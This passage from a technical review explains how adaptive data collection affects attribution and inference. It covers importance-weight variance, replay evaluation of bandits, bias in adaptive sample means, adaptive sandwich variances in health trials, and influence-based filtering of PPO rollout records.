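The ratios multiply from round to round. Suppose the original learner pulls arm 1 with probability 1/2 in every later round and the altered learner does so with probability 1/4. The weights always average 1, but after T rounds their variance is 1.25ᵀ − 1, which is 8.3 after 10 rounds and about 70,000 after 50. A typical 50-round future has a weight of about 0.0008, while a few rare ones have very large weights. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved that, for two fixed policies and under standard conditions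 on the environment, the variance of an estimate weighted this way grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

Removing one observation usually changes a policy much less than this. If the two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.49, the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.2 after 100 rounds. But the effect is then small too, so detecting it still takes many futures. The variance also stops growing if the altered learner's probabilities come to match the original's, because the ratios then return to 1.

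One common remedy is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. But this can increase the variance, as in a two-step example that Liu and colleagues constructed, where it rose from 0.12 to 0.24. The remedy also doesn't help when the outcome is the final learner, because every action can affect that learner.

Bottou and colleagues instead drop the samples with the largest weights and calculate a limit on the error this causes. Their confidence intervals show separately how much uncertainty comes from too few samples and how much from poor overlap. More data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty from small samples, but fixing poor overlap requires changing how the system randomises its choices.

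### Which parts of language-model training meet the condition

Rege does not check whether particular post-training systems meet the action-only condition, so applying it to them here is an inference. Prompts that the training program draws at random from a fixed list satisfy the condition, and so does a fixed grader. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open-weight model, describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. The network that predicts rewards in PPO changes during training, but it can count as part of the learner because the analyst knows its update rule and can rerun that rule on the recorded data.

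Rege also proves that the recollection effect is not recoverable if situations or rewards depend on the learner's state in an unknown way, even when the analyst knows the update rule and the action probabilities. The proof reuses the γ environments and treats the 0 or 1 in the second round as a reward or a situation.

A reward model that developers retrain during the run causes this problem if they use new answers from the current model and don't record them, because the rewards then depend on the learner in a way that the log doesn't show. If they retrain it only on answers in the log, its scores depend on recorded history, which the condition allows. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a critic trains alongside the policy and comments on the policy's attempts, and the policy then tries again. An analyst would have to treat this critic as part of the learner and record the probabilities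 of its comments too.

Users who react to the model raise the same difficulty. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor releases versions of its coding model to users and turns their responses into rewards. The condition can still hold if a user's next request depends only on answers in the log, but it fails if people bring harder tasks because they heard elsewhere that the latest version was good.

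Overlap can also fail. Many systems let the model choose only among its most likely next tokens (word fragments) and give all others probability zero. If an observation is removed, the altered model might choose a token that the original could never have produced. *DeepSeek-V3.2* handles a similar mismatch, between the policy that wrote the answers and the newer policy in training, by storing the list of permitted tokens and applying it to both. In attribution, this would make the ratios valid again, but only for an altered model restricted to the original model's list. There are also many ratios, because every token is an action and an answer of 1,000 tokens contributes 1,000 of them.

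### Rerunning a learner on a log of random choices

For some bandits, a log of random choices is enough to rerun an altered learner without any ratios. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, developed the method for the main news panel on Yahoo's front page. For a small share of visitors, Yahoo picked the featured article at random from a pool of about 20. This produced about 40 million recorded visits over ten days in November 2009.

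The method goes through the log one visit at a time, and the learner picks the article it would show to that visitor. If its choice matches the recorded article, the learner updates on whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise the method skips the visit without updating the learner. With K articles, each visit has a 1/K chance of a match, whatever the learner's state. Li, Chu and colleagues proved that the resulting history has exactly the same distribution as a live run if visits are independent and come from one fixed distribution. A run of T rounds uses KT recorded visits on average, so 40 million visits and 20 articles allow about 2 million rounds.

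The learner collects its own data in such a rerun, so both channels operate. Li, Chu and colleagues used the method to compare algorithms, but it could also measure a recollection effect by running the learner with and without one observation's learning weight and letting each version find its own matches. The method works only if the log comes from random choices made outside the learner and actions don't affect later situations. A maze fails the second condition because the next recorded square depends on the recorded step.

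The estimates agreed well with live traffic. For a fixed rule that Yahoo was already using, the estimated click rates were close to the live ones every day. For learning algorithms, the team compared a simple model with two that were more personalised, and divided each model's estimated click rate by its live click rate. They used ratios because editors sometimes forced an article onto the page without recording it. If the method is accurate, the ratio should be the same for every model on a given day. Plotting one model's daily ratios against another's gave slopes of 1.02 over 16 days and 1.11 over 18 days, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But Yahoo updated the live models with data from the random traffic, so this comparison is only weak evidence about learners that train on the results of their own choices. The support for using the method on those learners comes from the proof.

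Random variation is a bigger obstacle to measuring the effect of a single observation. When the team reran three bandit algorithms 100 times each on random halves of a log of 4 million visits, the estimated click rates had standard deviations of 1% to 2.5%. One click among thousands would normally have a much smaller effect. Running both versions of the learner through the same log would cancel some of this noise, because they would keep the same visits wherever their choices agreed.

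In other cases, a single observation determines every later choice. Li, Chu and colleagues describe an algorithm that chooses between two arms based on its first visitor and then always picks the same arm. One arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the algorithm is equally likely to choose either. Its average reward across runs is 0.5, but the average within any one run is 0 or 1, however long the run lasts. Estimating the average across runs therefore requires running the algorithm many times.

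News articles also age while the method skips visits. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) compares this to time passing K times faster, where K is the number of articles. With 20 articles, the rerun learner gets only a twentieth of the visits a live learner would get before an article leaves the pool, so it depends more on each visit.

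### When users and advertisers respond

Bottou and colleagues tested reweighting on Bing. An advertisement needs a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks, the system multiplied the reserves by a random factor, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million result pages. The team used these pages to estimate how many advertisements and clicks, and how much revenue, other reserves would have produced. A separate share of traffic ran with reserves about 18% lower, and its results closely matched the estimates.

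The test deliberately excluded long-term reactions. Bing assigned each page view at random, regardless of user, so the same person could see pages from both versions. Someone who grew tired of too many advertisements would have visited less often, which would have reduced page views in both versions. The match therefore supports reweighting for immediate responses, but it doesn't show what would happen once users and advertisers had adjusted to lower reserves.

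Bottou and colleagues propose a way to include advertisers' adjustment. They assume that each advertiser sets its bid to maximise its own profit, and use randomised data to estimate how a small change to the system would shift the bids. The total effect is the direct effect with bids held fixed plus the effect of the shift in bids, the same kind of split as in Rege's Theorem 1. The profit assumption replaces information the log lacks. The method gives no estimate for advertisers whose advertisements rarely appear, or for those who would start bidding only after the change.

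## Averages and error bars from adaptive experiments

Many people use a bandit's data without caring about its final policy. For example, a drug company may run an adaptive trial to find its best treatment, and other scientists may then use the data to estimate how well each treatment works. The collection channel affects these estimates too, even when they are simple averages.

Suppose an arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. An experimenter pulls it once, then pulls it once more if the reward is 1 or switches to another arm if it is 0. Half of these experiments end with a single 0 from the arm, for a sample mean of 0. A quarter end with a 1 and a 0, for a mean of 0.5, and a quarter with two 1s, for a mean of 1. The expected sample mean is therefore 0.375, although the arm's true mean is 0.5.

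Each pull is fair. Over 1,000 experiments, the experimenter makes about 1,500 pulls and collects about 750 in rewards, or 0.5 per pull. The bias comes from calculating a mean within each experiment, because a first reward of 0 gets all the weight in its mean and a first reward of 1 gets only half.

In an experiment with two pulls, changing the first reward from 1 to 0 lowers the sample mean by exactly 0.5 if the second pull stays as recorded. If the experimenter collects the later data again after the change, the second pull never happens and the sample mean is 0. Before the change, the sample mean averaged 0.75 over the possible second rewards, so the average drop is 0.75. The update channel accounts for 0.5 of this drop, and the lost second pull accounts for the other 0.25. This example changes an observation's value instead of setting its learning weight to zero, but it involves the same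 two channels.

### Why adaptive averages tend to be too low

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that many common bandit algorithms cause this bias. Their theorem places two conditions on the rule that selects arms. The first, which they call Exploit, requires that if the rule picks an arm, it would still pick that arm if the arm's sample mean were higher and everything else, including the number of pulls, were the same. The second, independence of irrelevant options, requires that if the rule doesn't pick an arm, that arm's rewards don't affect which other arm it picks.

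If a rule meets both conditions, the expected sample mean of every arm after any fixed number of rounds is at most its true mean. The two are equal only if the arm's own rewards don't affect how often the rule picks it. With two arms, Exploit alone is enough. Nie and colleagues showed that the theorem covers these algorithms:

- greedy, which picks the arm with the highest sample mean
- ε-greedy, which does the same except for a small share of random picks
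- lil' UCB, an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to arms with few pulls
- Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far

The bias arises because the algorithm pulls an arm less often when its early rewards are low by chance, so the arm's sample mean tends to stay low. If the early rewards are high by chance, the arm gets more pulls, and these bring its sample mean back towards the truth.

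For a greedy learner with two arms and three rounds, Nie and colleagues calculated the bias exactly. Arm A pays 1 with probability a, arm B pays 1 with probability b, and both otherwise pay 0. The learner pulls each arm once, then pulls whichever paid more, choosing A if they tie. The biases are

A: −½ · a(1 − a) · b  B: −½ · b(1 − b) · (1 − a)

The opening example is the case a = 1/2 and b = 1, where the bias is −0.125 for A. If both arms pay 90% of the time, the bias is −0.041 for A and −0.005 for B. A gets the third pull unless it pays 0 and B pays 1. Since B usually pays 1, A usually misses out on a second pull if its first pays 0. B seldom gets a second pull whatever it pays, because A rarely pays 0. The paper's text states that B has the worse bias when both probabilities are close to 1, but by its formulas A does.

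The bias can be as large as the differences an experimenter wants to detect. Nie and colleagues simulated arms whose rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best two arms had means of 1 and 0.75. In runs of 8 to 40 rounds, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.37. With five arms and 100 rounds, at least three of the five sample means were too low in 59% to 74% of runs, depending on the algorithm. Longer runs almost eliminated the bias for ε-greedy, which keeps sampling every arm. For the greedy algorithm, it was still about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds.

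### Correcting the average

One way to remove the bias is to draw two rewards at every pull, using one to choose later arms and the other to calculate the average. This wastes half the data, and in the short simulations the resulting averages had a mean squared error 1% to 35% higher than that of the ordinary sample means. Dividing each reward by the probability of its pull, a form of the reweighting in the previous section, also removes the bias. For ε-greedy, this multiplied the mean squared error by 2.4 to 4.

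Nie and colleagues propose a conditional maximum likelihood method instead. It estimates the arm means as the values that make the observed rewards most likely, given the sequence of arms that the algorithm picked. The analyst must know the selection rule, and the experimenter must add random noise to the algorithm's choices during the experiment. Without the noise, a tiny change in a reward could switch a choice from certain to impossible, which makes the likelihood hard to maximise. The method left 1.6% to 18% of the original bias in the short simulations and cut the mean squared error by 1% to 60%.

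Data splitting and conditional maximum likelihood both change how the experimenter collects the data, so neither can correct an existing log. *Confidence intervals for policy evaluation in adaptive experiments* instead adjusts the weights on the observations to control how much each one adds to the variance. The resulting test statistic is approximately normal in large samples, which makes the confidence intervals usable.

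### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, had already described the same asymmetry in people and organisations. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Someone who has a bad first meal at a good restaurant may never go back and never find out that the meal was unusual. Someone who has a good first meal at a bad restaurant goes back, and the second visit corrects the mistaken impression.

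Denrell and March offered this as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations avoid risk because of their character. Suppose a learner returns to an arm only if the first reward from it was at least 0.5. It will always return to an arm whose reward is always 0.5, but only half the time to an arm whose reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, although both arms have the same mean. The learner appears risk-averse even though its rule includes no preference about risk.

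The effect also occurs when the learner samples an option less after a poor estimate without abandoning it completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to this case. Suppose the experimenter in the opening example makes one more pull after a first reward of 0 and three more after a first reward of 1. The expected sample mean is then 0.4375, which is closer to the true 0.5 but still too low.

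A learner can underestimate an arm and still be right to abandon it, if that arm is the worse one. But anyone who later uses the log to compare the two arms will overstate the difference between them.

### When the average is too high

The theorem of Nie and colleagues applies only if the analyst picks the arm and the number of rounds in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) showed in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the bias can be positive if the data influence either choice. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its true mean is 0.5. If the experimenter keeps pulling it and stops at the first 1, the expected sample mean is ln 2, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead pulls two such arms once each and reports the higher reward, the expected result is 0.75.

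For an arm that the analyst picks in advance, Shin and colleagues proved that

bias of the sample mean = −Cov(sample mean, number of pulls) / (expected number of pulls)

In the opening example, a high sample mean goes with more pulls. The covariance between the two is 0.1875 and the expected number of pulls is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. When the experimenter stops at the first 1, a high sample mean goes with fewer pulls. The covariance is then −0.386 and the expected number of pulls is 2, so the bias is +0.193.

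To generalise these examples, Shin and colleagues imagine a table, filled in before the experiment begins, with a column of rewards for each arm. Each pull of an arm reveals the next entry in its column, starting from the top. They then raise one entry and rerun the experiment with the rest of the table unchanged. Sampling is "optimistic" if the increase never gives that arm fewer pulls by any fixed round. Stopping is optimistic if the increase never makes the experiment last longer, and choosing is optimistic if it never makes the experimenter switch from reporting that arm to reporting another. As with the recollection effect, the altered experiment makes its own later choices. But both versions use the same table apart from the raised entry, so their later data can differ only because their choices do.

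Optimistic sampling alone makes the bias negative or zero, while optimistic stopping or optimistic choosing alone makes it positive or zero. When an experiment combines them, the net bias can have either sign. For lil' UCB, Nie and colleagues' theorem implies that every arm's sample mean is too low on average after a fixed number of rounds. But Shin and colleagues proved that if lil' UCB runs until its own stopping rule ends the experiment and then reports the arm it pulled most, that arm's sample mean is too high on average. A company that adopts this arm should therefore expect it to earn less than its sample mean from the experiment.

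The bias also varies greatly between arms. Shin and colleagues ran a UCB algorithm for 200 rounds on three arms with means of 1, 2 and 3, and found biases of −0.29, −0.36 and −0.006, respectively. The covariance formula helps explain why the best arm's bias can be so small. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if the standard deviation of an arm's number of pulls across runs is only 5% of its average, the bias is at most 5% of the sample mean's standard deviation.

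Recent work uses this kind of stability to justify ordinary confidence intervals, which assume that sample means are approximately normal. That assumption can fail in adaptive data. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes results showing that UCB algorithms avoid this failure because the number of times they pull each arm settles near a predictable value, and it modifies Thompson sampling to have the same property. Bandits concentrate their pulls on good arms, so information about different arms accumulates unevenly. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) notes that earlier stability conditions required the entire information matrix to settle, and uses a directional form of stability instead. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the main part of the bias for UCB1 and other standard algorithms. It finds that minimising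 regret, the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm, changes the bias by changing how strongly sampling responds to noise in the rewards.

### Trials in which participants share an algorithm

Some health apps use a learning algorithm to decide when to send each person a prompt. One person provides little data, so the algorithm often learns from everyone in the trial. One person's responses then change the treatments that other people receive, so data from different people are no longer independent. Ordinary error bars are valid only for independent data, so here they can be too small even when the estimate has almost no bias.

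In a hypothetical trial with 100 people, everyone gets a message in the first week, and each person responds with probability 1/2. In the second week, the algorithm sends each person a message with probability equal to the share who responded in the first week. Everyone who gets the second message brushes their teeth that evening, and nobody else does. The analyst wants to know the share who would brush if the algorithm had learned from an unlimited number of people. That share is 1/2.

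The ordinary standard error of the second-week average is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. But the first-week share also varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.05, and this variation carries over into the second week, so the average's true standard deviation is about √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. A 95% interval based on the ordinary standard error therefore contains the true value only about 83% of the time. Recruiting 10,000 people wouldn't correct this coverage, because both sources of variation would shrink by the same factor.

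The missing variation comes from the collection channel. Changing one person's first-week response from yes to no doesn't change the second-week average in the recorded data. But if the second week were run again, the change would lower everyone's chance of a message by 0.01, and so lower the expected average by 0.01. Changing one person's second-week outcome also moves the average by 0.01. The ordinary standard error includes this effect but omits the equally large one through the policy.

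### The sandwich variance and the term it leaves out

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, derived a correction for trials of this kind. It applies to any estimate θ that makes the contributions ψᵢ, one from each person, average to zero. For a plain average, ψᵢ = Yᵢ − θ, where Yᵢ is person i's outcome. Least squares and maximum likelihood estimates also have this form.

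If the n people in the trial were independent, the variance of a single estimated number would be approximately

variance ≈ (1/n) · A⁻¹ · (average of ψᵢ²) · A⁻¹

A is the rate at which the average of ψ changes as θ moves. Statisticians call the formula the sandwich variance because it has A⁻¹ on both sides of the average in the middle. For a plain average, A is −1, so the formula reduces to the variance divided by n.

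With everyone else's data fixed, person i shifts the estimate by about −A⁻¹ψᵢ/n. This has the same form as the influence functions in the first section, an inverse Hessian times a gradient, but the unit is a person's whole record instead of one occurrence. The ordinary sandwich variance is the sum of the squares of these fixed-log influences.

Zhang and colleagues' adaptive sandwich variance has the same bread but replaces ψᵢ in the meat with

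ψᵢ + V₁b₁ᵢ + V₂b₂ᵢ + … 

with one extra term for each policy that the algorithm learned during the trial. Here bₜᵢ measures how much person i shifted the parameters of the policy learned after decision time t, including shifts through earlier policies. Vₜ measures how much the average of ψ changes when those policy parameters move. The product Vₜbₜᵢ therefore follows person i's data into the policy, from the policy into people's treatments, and from those treatments into the estimate. In the trial with 100 people, V is 1 and b is the person's first-week response minus 1/2. The average square doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, which gives the correct standard error of 0.071.

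The correction changes only the error bar. Zhang and colleagues' proof weights the data by ratios of action probabilities, like those in the previous section, but the analyst doesn't need these ratios to calculate the estimate.

The extra terms are zero in large samples when the estimate's target is what Zhang and colleagues call "policy invariant", meaning that small changes in the policy don't change the average of ψ. This happens when the analyst's model of the outcome is correct. For instance, a treatment effect that is the same for everyone at all times doesn't depend on how often the algorithm gave the treatment. Zhang and colleagues still recommend the adaptive version, because models in digital health are rarely exactly right.

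### How often the intervals contain the true value

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in simulated trials with 50 decision times, 2,000 repetitions of each setting, and either 50, 100 or 500 people. The algorithm gave the treatment with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, based on its current estimate of the benefit. A steepness parameter controlled how strongly the probability responded to that estimate. A person's recent treatments also affected their rewards, but neither the algorithm's model nor the analyst's included this effect. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals for the treatment effect contained its target value.

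| Effect of recent treatments | Steepness | Ordinary, 50 people | Ordinary, 500 people | Adaptive, 50 people | Adaptive, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 75.8% | 73.1% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 86.7% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 83.5% | 80.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 54.9% | 45.9% | 90.9% | 95.3% |

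The ordinary intervals did worse when the algorithm adapted more strongly and when the analyst's model was further from the truth. In the worst case, they contained the target 45.9% of the time. If the estimates were approximately normal, those intervals were about a third as wide as 95% coverage required. As in the 100-person example, adding participants didn't solve the problem. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed close to 95% in most settings and was lowest, at 90.9%, with 50 people and the strongest adaptation.

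These percentages measure the analyst's uncertainty about a treatment effect, not the quality of the algorithm's final policy. An algorithm could learn an excellent policy in a trial whose ordinary error bars were far too small.

The correction requires every treatment to keep some minimum probability and the policy to change smoothly with its parameters. The policy must also approach a fixed target as the number of people grows. An algorithm that always gives the treatment with the higher estimated benefit breaks these conditions. Suppose two treatments improve brushing equally, but one of them causes more people to delete the app. Such an algorithm would favour one of them by chance, so the deletion rate would differ from one trial to the next, however large the trials were. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) shows that many standard estimates can vary across repeated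 trials in the same way. It defines a class of "replicable" bandit algorithms and proves that, when a trial uses one of them, a wide variety of common estimates converge as the trial grows.

### From simulations to real trials

Evidence from real trials is scarce. The systematic review *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026) found 23 studies that adjusted the final analysis for adaptive data collection and 12 that relied mainly on properties of the design. One applied study used a conventional analysis with no explicit adjustment. Support for these methods came mostly from theory and simulations. A package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, now analyzes adaptive experiments that pool data across users and aims to keep their standard errors valid.

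Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe a trial of Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people, but the team analysed data from only 72 because an engineering fault had spoiled the rest. Twice a day for 70 days, a shared algorithm decided whether to send each person a prompt. It used one model for all participants and updated it every Sunday with everyone's data so far.

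The algorithm has the features that the adaptive sandwich variance needs. It kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, and the team replaced the abrupt rule in standard Thompson sampling with a smooth curve to make the results more replicable. But about five people joined every two weeks, so later participants began with a policy shaped by earlier participants' data. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 theory assumes that everyone goes through the decision times together, so a trial with staggered entry would need an extension of that theory.

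Oralytics also had a rule that fits the first section's definition of removal. If a data point arrived damaged or incomplete, the system stored it but left it out of the policy updates, giving it a learning weight of zero. This happened on two occasions during the trial. The participants' later data then came from a policy that had not learned from those points, as in a recollection effect. The size of the effect is unknown because the trial ran only once, so there are no data from participants whose policy did learn from those points.

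## Scoring records within one round of PPO

A PPO agent collects new data dozens or hundreds of times during training, so the effect of one observation can pass through many rounds of altered data. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this difficulty by measuring the effect only up to the end of the round in which the agent collected the observation. They tested the approach on six simulated tasks, including crossing a grid, driving on a highway and landing a spacecraft.

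### The record, the target and the score

Each score is for one record, the rollout buffer's entry for one step of the agent. In these experiments the buffer holds 2,048 records. PPO goes through the buffer ten times in batches of 64, so a round makes 320 updates. A record's score covers all ten of its uses.

Hu and colleagues use two targets:

- **Action:** ln π(a | s), the log of the probability that the policy gives to a chosen action a in a chosen situation s.
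- **Return:** the average of Â · ln π(a | s) over the buffer, where Â is the advantage estimate of each recorded action.

The return target is a substitute for the agent's expected total reward. Measuring that reward directly would require new episodes for every policy, and totals vary widely between episodes. The return target instead uses data the agent already has, and it rises when the policy gives more probability to actions with positive advantage estimates and less to actions with negative ones.

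The score adapts TracIn. For record i it is

score(i) = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇ℓⱼ(i)

where the sum runs over the updates that used the record, f is the target, θⱼ are the parameters at update j, and ℓⱼ(i) is the record's contribution to the quantity that PPO tries to increase. A positive score means that the record pushed the parameters in a direction that raises the target.

The return score is simpler at the start of the round, before the policy has changed. At that point, record i contributes the gradient gᵢ = Âᵢ · ∇ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ), and the gradient of the return target is the average of these contributions over the buffer. The record's score is therefore the dot product of gᵢ and the average g. A negative score means that gᵢ points partly against the average gradient.

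The score can identify harmful records only when the records in the buffer together push the policy in roughly the right direction. Suppose a buffer has four records of the same good action in the same situation. If three have an advantage estimate of +1 and one has −1, the mistaken record gets the negative score. But if three have −1 and one has +1, the negative score goes to the only correct record.

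*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this as an assumption of a related method, which scores whole stretches of behaviour by their agreement with the average gradient of the current batch. The paper also notes that each stretch contributes to that average, so one with a very large gradient can get a positive score while opposing all the others. This matters less in a buffer of 2,048 records than in a small batch.

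### Why stopping at the end of the round works

PPO collects no new data between the first and last updates of a round, so removing a record from the updates can't change the other records the agent learns from in that round. For a target measured at the end of the round, the collection channel is therefore absent, and the fixed-log effect equals the recollection effect. The altered policy may still behave differently in tests, but the agent does not learn from the test episodes.

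The score still only approximates that effect because, like TracIn, it omits how removing a record changes later updates. *RL-IF* includes a factor for each of those updates.

The collection channel matters again when the target lies in a later round, because the policy at the end of round 5 collects the buffer for round 6. Hu and colleagues warn that the error from ignoring the channel could grow exponentially over rounds. They considered it hard to include because an agent picks its actions at random, and a random pick has no gradient. Rege's formulas differentiate the probability of the data instead, and *RL-IF* uses the same idea to estimate effects across rounds.

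### What harmful records have in common

In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid and gets a reward of 1 only if it reaches the goal without falling into a hole. Hu and colleagues examined the 100 records with the lowest return scores in round 5. These included steps away from the goal with positive advantage estimates and steps towards it with negative ones. They found the same pattern in rounds 2 and 10, and similar errors in MiniGrid, where the agent sees only the squares near it.

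The paper checks the advantage estimates in FrozenLake against Monte Carlo estimates, which average the rewards that actually followed the same action in the same situation. Among the lowest-scoring fifth of records, the two estimates often had opposite signs and differed greatly. The text describes a strong negative correlation between a record's influence and the product of its two estimates, but the plot ranks records from most helpful to most harmful, so the product falls as records become more harmful.

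The simplified formula predicts this pattern. An advantage estimate with the wrong sign reverses the record's gradient, which then opposes the buffer's average gradient if most of the estimates have the right sign.

Hu and colleagues also tried removing records whenever the two estimates had opposite signs, without using influence scores. This sped up learning in FrozenLake nearly as much as their own method, but made learning worse than standard PPO in MiniGrid. The agent rarely meets the same situation twice in MiniGrid, so the Monte Carlo estimates may have been too noisy there. The evidence that wrong advantage estimates cause the harm is therefore strongest in FrozenLake, the smallest environment.

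### How influential records change during training

With the action target, the same scores can show how an agent learns a particular habit. In the driving task Highway, Hu and colleagues studied the action of slowing down when close behind another car, and compared the highest-scoring records as training progressed.

At first, the most influential records were those where the agent slowed down and the advantage estimate was positive, or where it did something else and the estimate was negative, regardless of nearby traffic. Later, the top records came mostly from situations like the target, with the agent close behind another car. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero, and the only clear pattern left in the top records was the link between action and advantage.

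To measure this change, the team calculated how much scores differed between records of similar situations, which they call roughness. They used the fully trained network to judge similarity. Roughness was high at first, dropped sharply in the middle of training and then stayed low with small fluctuations. They found the same three phases in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height. These results cover only one habit in each of two tasks, which is a narrow basis for a general account of how agents learn.

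### Removing records and training again

Hu and colleagues also tested whether removing records with negative return scores helps. For each round separately, they removed all of these records, repeated the round's updates from the same starting policy, and compared the test return with that of the policy trained on the full buffer. They used three random seeds. Removing these records mostly raised the return, while removing a similar number of random records mostly lowered it.

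Round 9 in Highway was an exception, as removal lowered the return. Standard PPO also got worse in that round. This fits the example with four records, in which the correct record gets the negative score because most of the buffer is mistaken.

These comparisons measure the effect of actually removing records, over exactly the period the scores cover. But they remove many records at once, so they don't show whether any single record's score is accurate.

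Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) applies the same idea in every round:

1. The agent collects a buffer with its current policy.
2. IIF scores every record, using only the parameters at the start of the round to save time.
3. It removes a fixed share of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative.
4. PPO trains on the rest, and the new policy collects the next buffer.

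IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance, depending on the task. Its final return was higher in almost every task, while random filtering did worse than no filtering. Scoring took at most a quarter of a second per round, and smaller buffers made the updates faster. IIF matched standard PPO's best return in 29% to 72% less time than a full standard run.

The team tuned the share of negative-scored records to remove for each task and reported the best setting, which was a half in FrozenLake, Acrobot and Highway, an eighth in MiniGrid and LunarLander, and a sixteenth in the walking task BipedalWalker. Removing all the negative-scored records often worked less well. In LunarLander, it reduced the average number of rounds needed by only 9%, compared with 28% when IIF removed an eighth. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the effects of removing several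 records don't simply add up.

Later tests of IIF gave more mixed results. *RL-IF*, which has several of the same authors, compared it with an unfiltered variant of PPO on six tasks. IIF needed 53% to 86% as much data, but it took 10% longer on the robot task Ant and 33% longer on FrozenLake. Jia and colleagues ran IIF on two MiniGrid tasks with five seeds. In an empty room, all the methods ended with similar returns. In a harder task, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, IIF learned clearly more slowly than their own filter, which works on whole stretches of behaviour. Hu and colleagues also used IIF to make a language model's answers less toxic.

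In a full IIF run, each policy trained on filtered data collects the next buffer, so both channels operate. The faster learning shows that filtering works when applied throughout the run. But the team never removed a single record and then let the agent collect all its later data afresh, so the result doesn't show that a record's score predicts its effect on the final agent. They acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, which they attribute partly to TracIn but mainly to the difficulty of tracing effects when the data and the policy depend on each other.

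### Letting the data respond for L rounds

Rege clarifies what local scores mean by defining a series of effects that runs from the fixed-log effect to the recollection effect. Suppose the observation occurs in round t and training ends after round T. The altered learner collects its own data for the next L rounds. After that, a copy of the learner collects the data instead. The copy has trained on the same history as the altered learner, but gave the observation its normal weight. The altered learner keeps training on the data the copy collects until round T.

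If L is 0, the copy collects all the later data, and the result is the average fixed-log effect. If L is T − t, the altered learner collects all of it, and the result is the recollection effect. For a small change in the observation's weight, Rege's Theorem 6 gives the exact difference between the recollection influence and the depth-L influence:

omitted part = sum, over rounds s from t + L + 1 to T, of the average of Ξₛ

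Ξₛ = Σ (rate of change in the probability of z) · [V(z) − V]

The sum in Ξₛ runs over every z that could happen in round s. The rate is with respect to the observation's weight. V is the original learner's expected final outcome before round s, and V(z) is its expected final outcome once z has happened.

The part of the recollection influence that the depth-L influence omits can shrink slowly as L grows. This happens in the earlier 100-round bandit, where the fixed-log effect left out more than 60% of the recollection effect. The first later round contributes about 1% of the recollection influence, and each contribution after that is about 1% smaller than the one before. The depth-L influence is about 47% of the recollection influence with L = 10 and about 76% with L = 50. Keeping the omitted part below 10% requires an L of about 76.

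Rege interprets the method of Hu and colleagues as a practical stand-in for a depth-L effect with a small L and a nearby checkpoint as the target. When the target is the policy at the end of the same round, there are no later rounds, so L must be 0 and the score misses nothing from the collection channel. As a measure of a record's effect on the final agent, the score leaves out even more than the fixed-log effect does, because it stops after one round, while the fixed-log effect includes all later updates on the recorded data.

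Rege also shows how to choose L from a tolerance, the largest error one is willing to accept. The omitted part is at most

B · Σ Sₛ · Dₛ · ρₜ₊₁ · … · ρₛ₋₁

with the sum again running from round t + L + 1 to round T. The symbols are upper limits on the three factors behind the gap: B and the ρs on propagation, Sₛ on the sensitivity of data collection and Dₛ on the spread of outcomes. B covers the observation's own update, and each ρ covers how much one later round can magnify a difference in parameters. The smallest L that brings the bound below the tolerance is sufficient.

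The L needed to meet the tolerance depends heavily on ρ. Suppose there are 100 later rounds, B · S · D is 0.01 in each, and the tolerance is also 0.01. If every round shrinks differences by at least 10%, so that ρ is 0.9, an L of 22 is enough. If ρ is 1, L must be 99. If ρ is 1.1, the last rounds could matter most under the bound, and only full recollection is sure to meet the tolerance.

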